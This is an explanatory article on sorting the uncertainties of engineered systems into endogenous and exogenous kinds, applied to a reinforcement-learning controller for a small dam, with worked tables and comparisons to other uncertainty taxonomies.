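# Exogenous and endogenous uncertainty in system design, and its use for learned controllers

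## What the two kinds of uncertainty are

In engineering design, uncertainty is whatever designers do not know, or know only roughly, when they have to commit to a design, such as how long a bearing will last, how many people will buy the product, or how the weather will affect it. Engineers often sort these unknowns by whether they come from inside or outside the system boundary, the line between what the designer or firm decides and what it must take as given. *Endogenous* uncertainty comes from inside the boundary, so the designer can influence it to a large extent. *Exogenous* uncertainty comes from outside, and the designer has little or no influence on it. For a firm that makes pumps, the failure rate of a new pump is endogenous and next year's copper price is exogenous.

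The distinction helps the firm choose how to respond to each uncertainty. It can run pumps on a test bench until it knows the failure rate. It can't learn the future copper price by testing, so it needs a product that it can still sell at several copper prices. *Comparison of ilities for protection against uncertainty in system design* (2013), an article on properties such as reliability and flexibility, classes the first response as reducing uncertainty and the second as protecting the system against it. It argues that protection is the only practical response in most situations, because some sources of uncertainty, such as a later change in how people use the system, are impossible or impractical to reduce.

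The same distinction applies to controllers. A controller is the part of a system that sets, from moment to moment, how the rest of it operates, such as how far a valve opens or how much water a dam releases. An engineer can write the controller's rule by hand or have a computer find it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A controller produced this way, called a *learned controller*, has the ordinary unknowns of any machine. It also has unknowns that come from the learning process: the formula that scored the attempts, the algorithm that searched for the rule, and the simulated or real environment in which the attempts took place.

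### Inside and outside the boundary

*A Classification of Uncertainty for Early Product and System Design* (de Weck, Eckert and Clarkson, 2007) is written from the point of view of a firm that develops and manufactures products. It defines uncertainty as both the probability that assumptions made during design are wrong and the presence of facts that nobody knows about. It draws on *A Framework for Understanding Uncertainty and its Mitigation and Exploitation* (Hastings and McManus, 2004), which treats the word as neutral because an unknown may turn out better or worse than expected.

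Hastings and McManus distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of definition. A team lacks knowledge if it doesn't have the fatigue properties of an aluminum alloy, and lacks definition if it hasn't yet chosen the alloy. The High Speed Civil Transport, a supersonic airliner project, still lacked definition when it was cancelled, because it had specified its rivet spacings but not its fuselage materials or its markets. A lack of definition is endogenous almost by construction, since the designer ends it by deciding. A lack of knowledge can be endogenous or exogenous.

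De Weck and colleagues divide endogenous uncertainty into two contexts. The *product context* covers the technology itself, meaning its reliability, its durability, and any unmodeled interactions between parts. Using proven parts does not remove this uncertainty, because a component that works well in one product may fail in another that places slightly different demands on it. The *corporate context* covers the firm's own strategy, planning and contracts. DaimlerChrysler's PT Cruiser sold so well in the 2000 and 2001 model years that demand exceeded the capacity of the Mexican plant that built it. A plant in Illinois had spare capacity, but its planners had not made the paint shop tall enough for the car. By one estimate, this oversight cost $480 million in forgone pre-tax profit. The shortfall arose from both an external surge in demand and the firm's own choice of paint shop height.

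Three contexts lie outside the boundary: the *use context* (the terrain, the climate, the skill of the operators), the *market context* (demand, competitors, exchange rates) and the *political and cultural context* (regulation, fashion, the nature of warfare). Problems can come from events that seem unrelated to the product. In 1999 the United States put sanctions on European luxury goods because of a dispute over banana imports, and Scottish makers of cashmere sweaters suffered badly.

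The boundary between the two kinds is less sharp than a list of five contexts suggests. De Weck and colleagues use the management scholar Donald Lessard's picture of uncertainties as layers, with technical and project risks at the core and natural events such as weather on the outside. The designer's influence falls steeply from the inner layers to the outer ones. A firm has more or less full control over its technical architecture, may affect future regulation a little through lobbying, and has no influence on whether a hurricane comes. It can still reduce the hurricane's consequences by buying flood insurance or lining up a second supplier. Firms that could not change a regulation or a fashion alone may influence it considerably together.

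### Satellite telephones and a tank in the desert

Iridium and Globalstar pioneered mobile telephone service by satellite in the late 1990s. The engineering succeeded, but Iridium lost roughly $5 billion and Globalstar roughly $3.5 billion. The companies had conceived their systems around 1990, and by the time the satellites were in orbit, ground-based mobile networks had taken the market. The spread of those networks was an exogenous uncertainty because neither company could have stopped it. Their exposure to it was largely a design decision, since each company controlled how heavily its design relied on the market forecast. De Weck and colleagues judge that the systems were too inflexible to shrink or to switch to another type of service or coverage.

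The M1 Abrams tank is a more complicated case. Its designers expected a war in central Europe's moderate climate. In Iraq, the share of Abrams tanks ready for combat fell to 78%, when it should have been 90%. Crews were driving the tanks up to 4,000 miles a year, five times as far as at their home bases. The U.S. Air Force's *DOD examines high operational tempo's effect on equipment* reports the same ratio in monthly figures, about 65 miles in peacetime and about 325 in Iraq.

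De Weck and colleagues put much of the blame on sand, which clogged the mechanisms and made parts fail early. Other accounts also point to supply. According to the newspaper Dawn, the US commander in Iraq complained in a December 4, 2003 letter to Army leaders that a shortage of spare parts threatened combat operations. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Defense Logistics* (2005), found that major combat had put the equivalent of three years of high-intensity training on the Army's tanks and fighting vehicles. Mileage, bad roads and extreme heat wore out their track shoes, the metal pieces that make up the track. GAO also found that the Army had not updated its requirements for wartime stocks of spare parts since 1999, and that its forecasting model could not switch to wartime conditions.

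Whether an uncertainty is exogenous or endogenous depends on the designer, so anyone who sorts uncertainties has to name the designer first. The shortage of track shoes was exogenous for the tank's designers, because the desert, the mileage and the stock of spares were all outside their control. The Army designs its own supply system, so the number of track shoes in stock was its decision, and only the terrain and the enemy were given.

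### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the basic setting as an agent interacting with an external environment. At a dam, the agent is the controller, and the environment is everything else, including the reservoir, gates, river, and people who use the water.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as a dam's water level and inflow today. The *action* is the controller's output, here the amount of water to release. The *reward* is a number that scores the step, and the *reward function* is the formula that computes it. The formula might add points for meeting demand and subtract points for flooding. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the *policy* as a mapping from states to actions. It can be a table with one row for each water level, or a neural network with millions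 of adjustable numbers.

Training repeats a short cycle many times. The program reads the state, applies an action, and then reads the next state and the reward. The learning algorithm uses these records to estimate which actions tend to lead to high reward, and it adjusts the policy to take them more often. The goal is to maximize the sum of rewards over time, because an action can have delayed effects. At a dam, for example, a release that does no harm today can leave the reservoir too low in a dry month. The program also has to take some actions as experiments, because the records don't show what reward an untried action would have produced.

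Training a policy through experimental releases from a real dam would be dangerous. It would also be slow, because collecting a year of river data takes a year. Engineers can instead train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present state and the action, and can run through centuries of operation in an afternoon. They then deploy the policy by connecting it to the real sensors and gates. In the simplest arrangement, they freeze the policy at deployment so that it stops learning.

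Older automatic control also measures a state and responds to it. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, control engineers or other subject-matter experts design the policy's parameters in the older approach, while an algorithm does so in the newer one. The designer of a learned controller chooses a reward function, an algorithm and a simulator, which together produce a rule such as "release 30 units when the level is above 70", instead of writing that rule directly. All three choices lie inside the system boundary, so uncertainty about them is endogenous, even when nobody can predict the resulting rule.

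Reinforcement learning has a boundary between agent and environment that readers from design engineering can easily confuse with the system boundary. By the usual convention, only the policy's choices belong to the agent. The gates, the sensors and even the reward function count as environment because the policy cannot change them at will. They are still inside the system boundary if the designer can change them, for example by ordering sturdier gates or rewriting the reward function.

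### Whether the quantity reacts

Whether a quantity responds to the controller is a separate question from who can influence it. A quantity is *action-independent* if its probabilities stay the same whatever the controller does, and *action-dependent* if they change with what the controller does. Rainfall on the catchment is action-independent, because it is equally likely with the gates open or shut. Water demand is action-dependent if users adapt to the releases.

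Two neighboring fields use "endogenous" and "exogenous" for this second distinction. One is operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) calls an uncertainty exogenous when its probability distribution is fixed regardless of the decision at hand, and endogenous when the distribution depends on that decision. In the paper, a manufacturer must choose which plants will make which products. A plant's location determines the tariff, which affects the price, and some buyers care where a product was made. Market demand therefore depends on the manufacturer's choice, so the paper calls it endogenous. In the 2007 classification, market demand is a standard example of exogenous uncertainty. Both labels are right under their own definitions, because the manufacturer influences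 demand but cannot set it.

Pantuso and Hewitt (2025), in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, describe two ways a decision can affect an uncertain quantity. It can change the probabilities of the quantity's possible values, or it can change when the value becomes known. In an example of the second, an oil company that drills an exploratory well learns the size of a gas reservoir sooner. Operations researchers call both cases endogenous uncertainty, but the size of the reservoir is action-independent, because drilling does not change how much gas is there.

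In reinforcement learning, the two words describe parts of the state. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, divide the state into an endogenous part, which the actions influence, and an exogenous part, which evolves regardless of them. The endogenous part need not be uncertain. In their trading example, a small investor's remaining budget can be calculated from each trade, and only the share price is uncertain. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a model called the Exo-MDP, in which the reward function and the endogenous dynamics are known and deterministic, so randomness enters only through the exogenous state. A design engineer could badly misread this, because a mistaken reward function is an endogenous uncertainty in the 2007 sense, and the Exo-MDP assumes that no such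 mistake exists.

It is simplest to use "endogenous" and "exogenous" for whether the designer can influence an uncertainty, and "action-dependent" and "action-independent" for whether it reacts to the controller. These two distinctions can vary separately, as four quantities around a dam illustrate.

| Quantity | Can the designer influence it? | Does it react to the controller's actions? |
|---|---|---|
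| Rainfall | No (exogenous) | No (action-independent) |
| Reward weights | Yes (endogenous) | No (action-independent) |
| Users' habits | Hardly (exogenous) | Yes (action-dependent) |
| Wear on the gates | Yes (endogenous) | Yes (action-dependent) |

The reward weights set how heavily the reward function penalizes, for example, a unit of spilled water relative to a unit of unmet demand. The designer may be quite unsure what they should be but can revise them, and moving the gates does not change them. The designer cannot control users' habits, such as what farmers plant, but the controller can influence them. If it releases water generously for two seasons, some farmers may switch to thirstier crops, which would increase demand. Gate wear belongs in the last row because the designer and the controller both affect it. The designer picks the materials, and a policy that moves the gates every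 hour wears them faster than one that moves them once a day.

The distinction affects whether an engineer can use past data to test a new policy. Last year's rainfall would have been the same under any policy, so the rainfall record can be used to test a new one. The demand record is less useful because it only shows what users wanted under last year's releases. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025), a machine learning paper that uses the two words in the operations research sense, identifies the same obstacle for methods that learn to predict an uncertain quantity and then act on the prediction. Its method for the exogenous case does not work for the endogenous case because it would need counterfactual information, meaning data on what would have happened if different decisions had been made.

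Deciding whether a quantity reacts to the controller can take judgment, partly because the answer can depend on the time scale. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of a controller that continually adjusts a cellular network's settings, and it treats the number, location and behavior of the customers as exogenous. That seems safe over a few minutes, but over a year customers with poor reception may leave for another provider, and their number then depends on how well the controller did. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* raises a related worry about shifts in political or economic conditions, which start outside the controller's influence but can interact with it in ways that make its environment drift.

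### A dam in numbers

A small dam is enough to make these ideas concrete. Its controller decides once a day how much water to release, and the reservoir then follows a simple balance:

next level = level + inflow − release

Maran and colleagues use the same equation for their reservoir example, in which the controller has to meet daily demand without letting the reservoir overflow. They treat the inflow as action-independent, which they acknowledge is an approximation. Their inflow is net of evaporation, which depends on the water's surface area. That area can change with the water level, which the releases affect. They note that the assumption holds for a reservoir with nearly vertical walls that loses little to evaporation compared with what its tributaries bring in, and the dam here is of that kind.

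The reservoir holds at most 80 units of water and starts at 60. Users need 20 units a day. Over three days the river brings 30, then 10, then 50 units. A *trace* is a recorded sequence of outside inputs like this one. If the balance comes out above 80, the excess spills over the dam and is lost.

Consider two very plain policies. One releases 20 units every day, exactly what users need. The other releases 30.

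| Day | Inflow | Level when releasing 20 | Level when releasing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 90, so 10 units spill | 60 |

Releasing 20 units a day meets demand exactly, but on the third day the balance reaches 90, so 10 units spill and the reservoir ends full at 80. Releasing 30 a day avoids the spill but sends 90 units downstream over the three days, 30 more than users needed, and the reservoir ends at 60. Which outcome is better depends on the reward function, particularly how heavily it weights a spilled unit relative to a surplus one. Both policies ignore the water level. A learned controller would normally use a subtler policy, such as releasing more as the reservoir fills, but it would face the same trade-off.

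The system boundary also determines which quantities the designer can change. Someone who designs only the controller has to take the reservoir's capacity of 80 units as fixed. A firm designing both the dam and its controller could raise the wall, and a reservoir of 90 units would have held all of the third day's water with releases of 20.

Neither designer can control how much water the river brings. If it had brought 10 units on the third day instead of 50, releasing 20 a day would have given levels of 70, 60 and 50 with no spill. Releasing 30 a day would have lowered the reservoir to 20, and the extra 30 units released would have brought no benefit. The controller has to commit to a release on the first morning, when the two cases are still indistinguishable.

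## Sorting the uncertainties of a learned controller

An engineer can sort a controller's uncertainties by drawing the system boundary, listing the sources of uncertainty, asking the same questions about each source, and then choosing how to model it. De Weck and colleagues end their 2007 article with a checklist that covers most of these steps. It has columns for where an uncertainty comes from, whether it is resolvable, whether it is continuous or discrete, and how to model it. They offer it as a starting point and don't claim it is comprehensive. For a controller, the checklist needs another column for whether the uncertain quantity reacts to the controller's actions.

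### Drawing the boundary and listing the sources

The engineer draws the boundary by naming the designer and listing what that designer may decide. Suppose a firm has a contract to automate the small dam described earlier. The firm supplies new gates, a level sensor and a learned controller, builds the simulator, and trains the operators. It must take the reservoir, the river, the water users and the law as they are.

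*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts a safety assurance method for machine learning to reinforcement learning. The adapted method begins with similar paperwork. Engineers collect the system's safety requirements and write descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the learned component. They use these to work out which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. These documents also provide a good first draft of the boundary, because a quantity that appears only in the description of the operating environment usually lies outside it.

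For the dam, the list of sources should include at least the reward, the learning algorithm, the simulator, the sensors, wear on the plant, the weather, the users, the operators and the rules governing the dam. Published lists help because engineers tend to overlook sources outside their own specialty. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* lists five places to look: the environment, the models, the system's own functions, its goals and its resources. Fraunhofer's researchers used this scheme to work out which tests a logistics robot needed. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), which covers software that adjusts itself while running, describes a classification with a separate group for human aspects, a useful reminder at a dam where people can override the controller.

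A broad entry such as "weather" needs splitting if its parts would get different answers. Tomorrow's inflow and the river's average inflow thirty years from now both depend on the weather, but a firm would study and model them differently.

### Questions to ask about each source

The engineer should ask who can change the quantity, whether it reacts to the controller, and whether time or money would resolve the uncertainty. The answer to the first question should be a person or office with a specific way to change the quantity, such as a purchase order or a line of code. If nobody inside the boundary has one, the uncertainty is exogenous.

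De Weck and colleagues call an uncertainty *resolvable* if enough investment or time would remove or greatly reduce it, and *irresolvable* if an ongoing random process keeps renewing it. Their example of an irresolvable uncertainty is the price of crude oil six months from now. Waiting six months reveals that price, but the price a further six months ahead will then be just as uncertain. Similarly, a dam's controller has a record of yesterday's inflow each morning, but not of today's.

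Uncertainties the firm can pay to reduce need different plans from those it can only wait out. The firm can pay for a test of the level sensor, but it has to wait for a regulator to rule on how much water the dam must release into the river. If waiting would resolve an uncertainty, it may be worth postponing the decisions that depend on it. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (2026), a paper on designing the parts of a system together, models this mathematically by allowing some decisions to be postponed until part of the uncertainty has resolved. The firm could make the minimum release an adjustable setting and enter the number after the ruling.

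Whether an uncertainty is resolvable is a separate question from whether it is endogenous, because some exogenous uncertainties can be resolved. In the oil industry, geology belongs to the outermost of Lessard's layers, where a firm has the least influence. Yet de Weck and colleagues' example of a *resolvable* uncertainty is the extent of an oil or gas reservoir, which a company can learn by drilling more exploration wells.

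### Choosing a model

The checklist includes two ways to represent an uncertainty, as a continuous random variable or as a set of discrete scenarios. For continuous variables, de Weck and colleagues describe a diffusion model and a lattice model.

A diffusion model starts from a known value and adds a random change at each step. The most popular one is geometric Brownian motion, which analysts also use for stock prices:

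ΔD/D = μΔt + σε√Δt

*D* is the uncertain quantity, such as demand, and *ΔD* is its change over a time step *Δt*. The average growth rate is *μ*, the volatility is *σ*, and *ε* is a new random draw at every step. The 2007 article describes *ε* as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which looks like a mistake. Such draws average one half, so demand would grow faster than *μ*, contradicting the article's formula for the mean. In the usual model, *ε* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

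De Weck and colleagues apply the model to demand for a satellite telephone system, starting from 50,000 users, with growth of 8% a year, volatility of 40% a year and monthly steps. Each month, demand grows by 0.7% on average, plus or minus a random change that is typically about 11.5%. The random part grows with the square root of time, so it is about twice as large over four years as over one.

A diffusion model can produce infinitely many futures, and an analyst has to sample them by computer. A lattice model avoids this by taking long steps and allowing only two moves at each step, up or down. The formulas that match it to the diffusion model are:

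u = e^(σ√Δt), d = 1/u, p = (e^(μΔt) − d) / (u − d)

Each step multiplies the value by *u* with probability *p*, and otherwise by *d*. With the satellite numbers and a step of three years, *u* is about 2, *d* is about 0.5 and *p* is about 0.51. The 50,000 users become roughly 100,000 or 25,000 after three years. Five steps cover 15 years and give 2⁵ = 32 possible paths, few enough for a designer to examine one by one.

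Scenario planning replaces the formula with a short list of possible futures. One example in the article uses ten scenarios for how many crewed missions to the Moon and Mars might need launch vehicles over four five-year periods. The planner can weight the scenarios by probability or treat them as equally likely. De Weck and colleagues recommend random variables where past data show a trend, and scenarios drawn from expert opinion for events such as fashion fads. For example, the Scottish knitwear maker Pringle typically sold about 500 copies of a certain sweater design, but sold more than 20,000 soon after the footballer David Beckham wore one on television. No analyst would have predicted that increase from the volatility of past sales.

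Geometric Brownian motion is a poor model of a dam's daily inflow because it does not revert to a seasonal average, so a simulated river could swell to several times its size and stay there. Recorded inflow traces are a better choice. A lattice suits quantities that change more slowly, such as a town's demand over several decades.

The diffusion equation also has no term for the controller's actions, so by itself it can only describe a quantity that doesn't depend on them. If large releases lead users to plant crops that need more water, the engineer has to add that effect, for example by making the growth rate *μ* depend on recent releases. *Modeling uncertainty*, a web page by the operations researcher Warren Powell, allows for such effects by writing the information that arrives after a decision as W(S, x), which may depend on the current state *S*, the decision *x*, or both.

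De Weck and colleagues advise modeling endogenous and exogenous uncertainties separately before combining them. The dam firm could train ten policies with different seeds, collect fifty inflow traces, and run every policy on every trace. If the scores differ mainly between policies, more work on training could help. If they differ mainly between traces, the firm should look for a policy that copes with a wider range of inflows.

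### Ten uncertainties at the dam

The table applies the procedure to the firm automating the dam, after it has signed the contract but before it has bought the sensor.

| Uncertainty | Who can change it? | Does it react to the controller's actions? | Is it resolvable? | How to model it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | The firm (endogenous) | No | Yes, by deciding | A few alternative sets of weights |
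| Policy that training produces | The firm (endogenous) | No | Mostly, by repeated runs and tests | Random variable: score across seeds |
| Simulator error at a given water level | The firm (endogenous) | No | Partly, by measuring the reservoir | Range of values for each parameter |
| Level sensor error | The firm, by its choice of sensor (endogenous) | No | Mostly, by bench tests | Random variable |
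| Gate wear | The firm (endogenous) | Yes | Partly, by endurance tests | Random variable that grows with gate movements |
| Operator overrides | The firm, by training (mostly endogenous) | Yes | Partly, by drills | Scenarios |
| Daily inflow | Nobody (exogenous) | No | No | Recorded traces |
| Average inflow in thirty years | Nobody at the dam (exogenous) | No | Only by waiting | Scenarios |
| Users' demand | The users (exogenous) | Yes | No | Lattice, with growth tied to releases |
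| Minimum-release rule | The regulator (exogenous) | Perhaps, over years | Yes, by waiting for the ruling | Scenarios |

Operator overrides depend on the controller because an operator who sees it empty the reservoir before a dry month is likely to step in. The minimum-release rule may also depend on it, since a regulator could tighten the rule if low releases killed fish. The simulator's error at any given water level doesn't depend on the controller, but the controller can affect how much error it encounters by changing the water level. If the firm has measured the reservoir only between 40 and 80 units, a policy that lets the level fall to 20 relies on the least certain part of the simulator.

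Users' demand is both exogenous and action-dependent, which is hard to express in the vocabulary of some fields. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a standard form of documentation for these systems, uses "exogenous feedback" for changes in an application domain in response to the deployed system. In the Exo-MDP, however, the exogenous part of the state is the part that does not respond to the controller's actions. An engineer who copies an entry from one document to another should therefore copy the answers to the questions as well as the label.

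### Why the reward and the algorithm fall mostly inside

In the table, uncertainties from the reward and the learning algorithm are endogenous, and most of those from the surroundings are exogenous. No published work seems to state this mapping, so the table combines the two classes from design engineering with sources of uncertainty from work on learned systems.

*Abstraction Engineering* (2024) comes closest. It distinguishes specification uncertainty (what counts as a valid result), model uncertainty (a learned model only approximates) and environment uncertainty. These correspond roughly to the reward, the product of the algorithm, and the environment, but the paper does not divide them by who can influence them. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) arranges the uncertainties of a learned model in layers. The core is the model's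 fit. The outer layers are the quality of the data the model receives in use and the chance that someone applies it outside the scope its developers trained and tested it for. The layers resemble Lessard's, with the developer's influence strongest at the core. But Kläs's scheme covers data-driven models in general and has no layer for a reward.

The reward belongs inside the boundary because the firm writes the formula and can rewrite it, but the goals behind the formula may come from outside. Rolls-Royce designed its Trent 1000 jet engine for a "total care" arrangement, under which it would pay for spares, service and overhaul. Halfway through the design, an Asian airline placed a large order under a traditional deal in which the customer buys the spare parts. According to de Weck and colleagues, this brought conflicting requirements into the process. A dam's owner could similarly decide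 midway through the controller's design that recreation on the lake matters more than irrigation. The firm would then have to change the reward weights for an exogenous reason, but it would still set them itself.

The learning algorithm is an endogenous source of uncertainty because the firm chooses it, decides how long to run it, and can discard a policy it doesn't like. Training involves chance, so the firm can't predict which policy it will get. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, and much of the remaining uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that a typical neural network is a deterministic function, yet people are quite uncertain about what it will do with new inputs. The firm can reduce that uncertainty through testing, but it has less influence if it buys a finished policy from a company that won't reveal its training methods.

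The environment is the hardest of the three sources to classify, because in reinforcement learning the term also covers the gates and the sensor, which the firm supplies. The environment is exogenous only after the engineer excludes the parts that the designer builds, buys or programs. At the dam, that leaves the river, the users, the regulator and the valley.

### Simulators, suppliers and operators

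The simulator is hard to classify because the firm wrote it, but the reservoir it imitates exists independently of the firm. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that combine computers with physical processes, puts imperfect simulations in its environment category, along with harsh weather and road obstacles. This grouping makes sense for recording what the uncertainty is about. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because the firm can improve a simulator, unlike the weather.

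An unknown fact and the simulator's error about it are separate uncertainties. Suppose that water seeps through the valley floor at an unknown rate. The rate is exogenous and resolvable, like the size of an oil reservoir. The simulator's error is the difference between the true rate and the rate in the code. The firm can reduce this error by measuring the seepage and updating the code, so the error is endogenous. But the firm can't create a record flood to find out how the spillway behaves in one, so for such conditions it has to train and test the controller on a range of assumptions.

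A supplier's sensor raises a different difficulty because the firm's influence over it changes with time. De Weck and colleagues say that a firm has more or less full control over its choice of suppliers. Before the purchase, the firm can compare models in a catalogue, each with its own noise and ways of failing. After the purchase, it can still test the sensor, calibrate it or install a second one beside it, but not redesign it. The sensor's error therefore remains endogenous, but the firm has fewer ways to change it. The supplier's own decisions, such as discontinuing the model, are exogenous throughout. The firm should therefore date its sorting table and revise it after each large commitment.

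The 2007 classification and the dam's table differ on operators. De Weck and colleagues put operator skill in the use context, which is exogenous. Their examples include mobile phones that elderly people could not use because the makers had misjudged their customers' abilities. Unlike a phone maker, which sells to strangers, the dam firm trains a handful of operators and can watch them practice, so their skill in running the controller is mostly endogenous for the firm.

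More training won't remove all of the operators' overrides. Powell lists overrides among *implementation errors*, his term for cases in which people or equipment do not carry out a decision as the model specified, and notes that a field worker may override an instruction because of local information. For example, an operator who has just seen a boat below the dam is right to keep the gate shut, and the firm shouldn't want training to prevent that. The table would be more accurate with one row for mistaken overrides, which training can reduce, and another for justified overrides, which depend on events outside the boundary.

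### Is the boundary arbitrary?

These cases invite the objection that the classification depends on a system boundary that anyone can redraw, so the label "endogenous" reflects only the choice of boundary, not a property of the dam. Suppose the regional water authority, rather than the firm, makes the table. The authority sets the price of water, so it has considerable influence over demand. If it also writes the minimum-release rule, that rule becomes endogenous too. A national government could also pay farmers to grow crops that need less water. Each wider boundary makes more uncertainties endogenous, until little except the weather remains exogenous.

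The critic is right that the label depends on the designer. It describes a relation between a quantity and someone who might change it, much as "affordable" describes a relation between a price and a buyer. Whether a particular family can afford a particular house is still a matter of fact. Similarly, once the engineer has named the designer, other people can check whether the label is correct. The authority can produce its schedule of water prices and show that it has the power to change them. The firm cannot change those prices, even if it draws a larger box on its diagram.

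Redrawing the boundary also leaves other answers in the table unchanged. Rainfall is still action-independent and demand is still action-dependent whether a firm or a government makes the list, so the same past records are safe for testing a new policy. A wider boundary rightly changes which remedies are available, because a government has more of them than a contractor.

The objection is harder to answer where nobody has clear control. Rueß and Burton describe self-driving cars that share heavy traffic with human drivers and with other manufacturers' automated cars, which follow different norms of behavior. The vehicles form temporary systems over which no single manufacturer has much control. They say this raises the question of what scope is appropriate for a safety analysis. Naming the designer doesn't answer that question, because nobody designs the behavior of the traffic as a whole.

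A boundary can also shift long after the design is complete. The British Ministry of Defence gave Rolls-Royce a 25-year contract to maintain four Nimrod aircraft, whose engines dated from the 1950s. The contract made Rolls-Royce responsible for engine wear that the owner might otherwise have had to deal with. De Weck and colleagues cite it as an example of a company having to maintain products for longer than it planned.

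A firm might also draw a narrow boundary to avoid responsibility. The dam firm could treat cleaning the sensor after handover as the owner's job, while the owner assumes the firm will do it. Each would then list a dirty sensor as exogenous, and nobody would clean it. The parties can guard against this by sorting the same list separately and comparing the results. If they all call an uncertainty exogenous but one of them could easily change it, they need to make someone responsible for it.

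### Other ways of sorting

Engineers can classify uncertainty in many other ways. *Surveying uncertainty representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 works on how to describe uncertainty, most of them about software or systems that combine computers with physical processes. It finds 13 dimensions among them, such as an uncertainty's location, source, level and timing, and lists inconsistent terminology among the main gaps. One work separates system-related from environment-related sources, which is close to the endogenous and exogenous classes. Most of the other schemes classify uncertainty by different properties, so an engineer can often add one to the table as an extra column.

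#### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

The most familiar alternative divides uncertainty into *aleatory* (or aleatoric), which comes from inherent randomness, and *epistemic*, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) illustrates the two with an automated taxi's navigation system. At the start of a day, the system lacks information about which roads are busy. This uncertainty is epistemic and shrinks as the taxi gathers experience. Uncertainty about delays from traffic lights and pedestrian crossings is aleatory, because the delays remain random however much the system learns.

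The division is useful as a warning about the limits of data. More river records will give the firm a better estimate of how often the dam faces 50 units of inflow in a day, but the firm still won't know whether tomorrow will be such a day. However, the division overlaps heavily with the checklist's distinction between resolvable and irresolvable uncertainties, and it does not identify who should act. It also fits the reward weights badly. Until the firm chooses them, they are what Hastings and McManus call a lack of definition, neither random nor discoverable by collecting more data.

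The labels, like the system boundary, depend on a choice. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) gives the example of a universe with two planets. An analyst who uses Newton's laws and knows the starting positions can calculate where each planet will be. If the analyst instead only counts how often a planet appears in each region of the same universe, the result is a probability, and the planet's position at a given moment is aleatory. Gansch and Adee therefore call aleatory uncertainty irreducible only *for a given choice* of probabilistic model. An engineer who gives up the system boundary because it depends on a choice will have the same problem with the labels.

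Gansch and Adee add a third class, *ontological* uncertainty, for relevant things that are missing from the model. In their example, a third planet causes the two planets to start moving in a way that neither model allows. At the dam, it might be a landslide into the reservoir that nobody thought to list. The table has no row for such an event, so none of its columns applies. De Weck and colleagues concede that their methods help only with known uncertainties. For this class, Gansch and Adee suggest continuing to observe the system after release and updating it, because designers can build in only what they already know.

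#### Types of randomness in reinforcement learning

In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) sort the randomness that a learning program faces into five types and build versions of Atari video games that contain them. One type corrupts the program's actions. Two others are independent of the actions. These are random events and *concept drift*, in which the rules of the environment change over time. The last two types concern observation. In one, the program has to extract the state from raw images, and in the other, part of the state is missing.

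They use "action-dependent" differently from the definition given earlier, applying it to a faulty link between the intended action and the executed one. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of jamming, whatever release the controller orders. They would call this action-dependent randomness. Under the definition used here, the jamming is action-independent because the controller's orders don't change its probability. It would become action-dependent only if frequent movement wore the gate and made jams more likely.

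The scheme helps a designer by separating drift from ordinary randomness and adding a category for missing information, such as how much water farmers pump upstream without a meter. The types of uncertainty also had different effects in experiments. Barsainyan and colleagues trained two algorithms that learn a model of the game as they play, using three seeds for each setting. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks, random events cut performance to 15% of the baseline. Performance fell less in Boxing, which they attribute partly to the player's chance to retreat and recover. When they hid much of the right half of the Boxing screen, the programs learned to keep their opponents in the visible part. A firm that has tested its controller only against random inflow therefore can't assume the controller will cope with a drifting climate or a missing measurement.

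#### Powell's twelve categories

Powell's list is the most detailed of these schemes, with twelve kinds of uncertainty: errors of observation, forecasting, inference, experiment and modeling, outside inputs, random changes in the system, implementation errors, communication errors, algorithmic instability, goal uncertainty and the wider environment. Powell uses it as a guide for finding the uncertainties in a particular problem. In Powell's examples, chess has only one of the twelve, the behavior of the opponent. Managing a mutual fund's cash involves more, and a public health problem such as vaccination can involve all twelve.

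Two of the categories are especially relevant to learned controllers. *Algorithmic instability* means that runs of the same algorithm can give different answers, as when training runs use different seeds. *Goal uncertainty* means that people solving the same problem may reach different answers because they want different things. At a dam, they would write different reward functions. Communication errors are easy to overlook. An operator who misreads the controller's display could release the wrong amount of water even if the controller and the gates work perfectly.

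The list is better for finding uncertainties than for classifying them. Powell introduces all twelve categories as ways in which *exogenous* information can affect a sequence of decisions. They include algorithmic instability, although the firm that runs the algorithm can do a great deal about it. The categories also overlap. Wind that pushes a drone off course counts as transitional uncertainty, which Powell describes as a form of exogenous input, but exogenous uncertainty is also a separate category.

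#### Vulnerabilities of embodied AI

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses "exogenous" and "endogenous" in nearly the same way as de Weck and colleagues. It covers the use of embodied AI, meaning AI in physical machines such as robots and drones, in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. Exogenous vulnerabilities come from changing environments and hostile interference. Endogenous ones come from within the system and include sensor limits, hardware wear and software defects. The classification depends on where the weakness is, so a sensor's limits count as endogenous whoever made the sensor.

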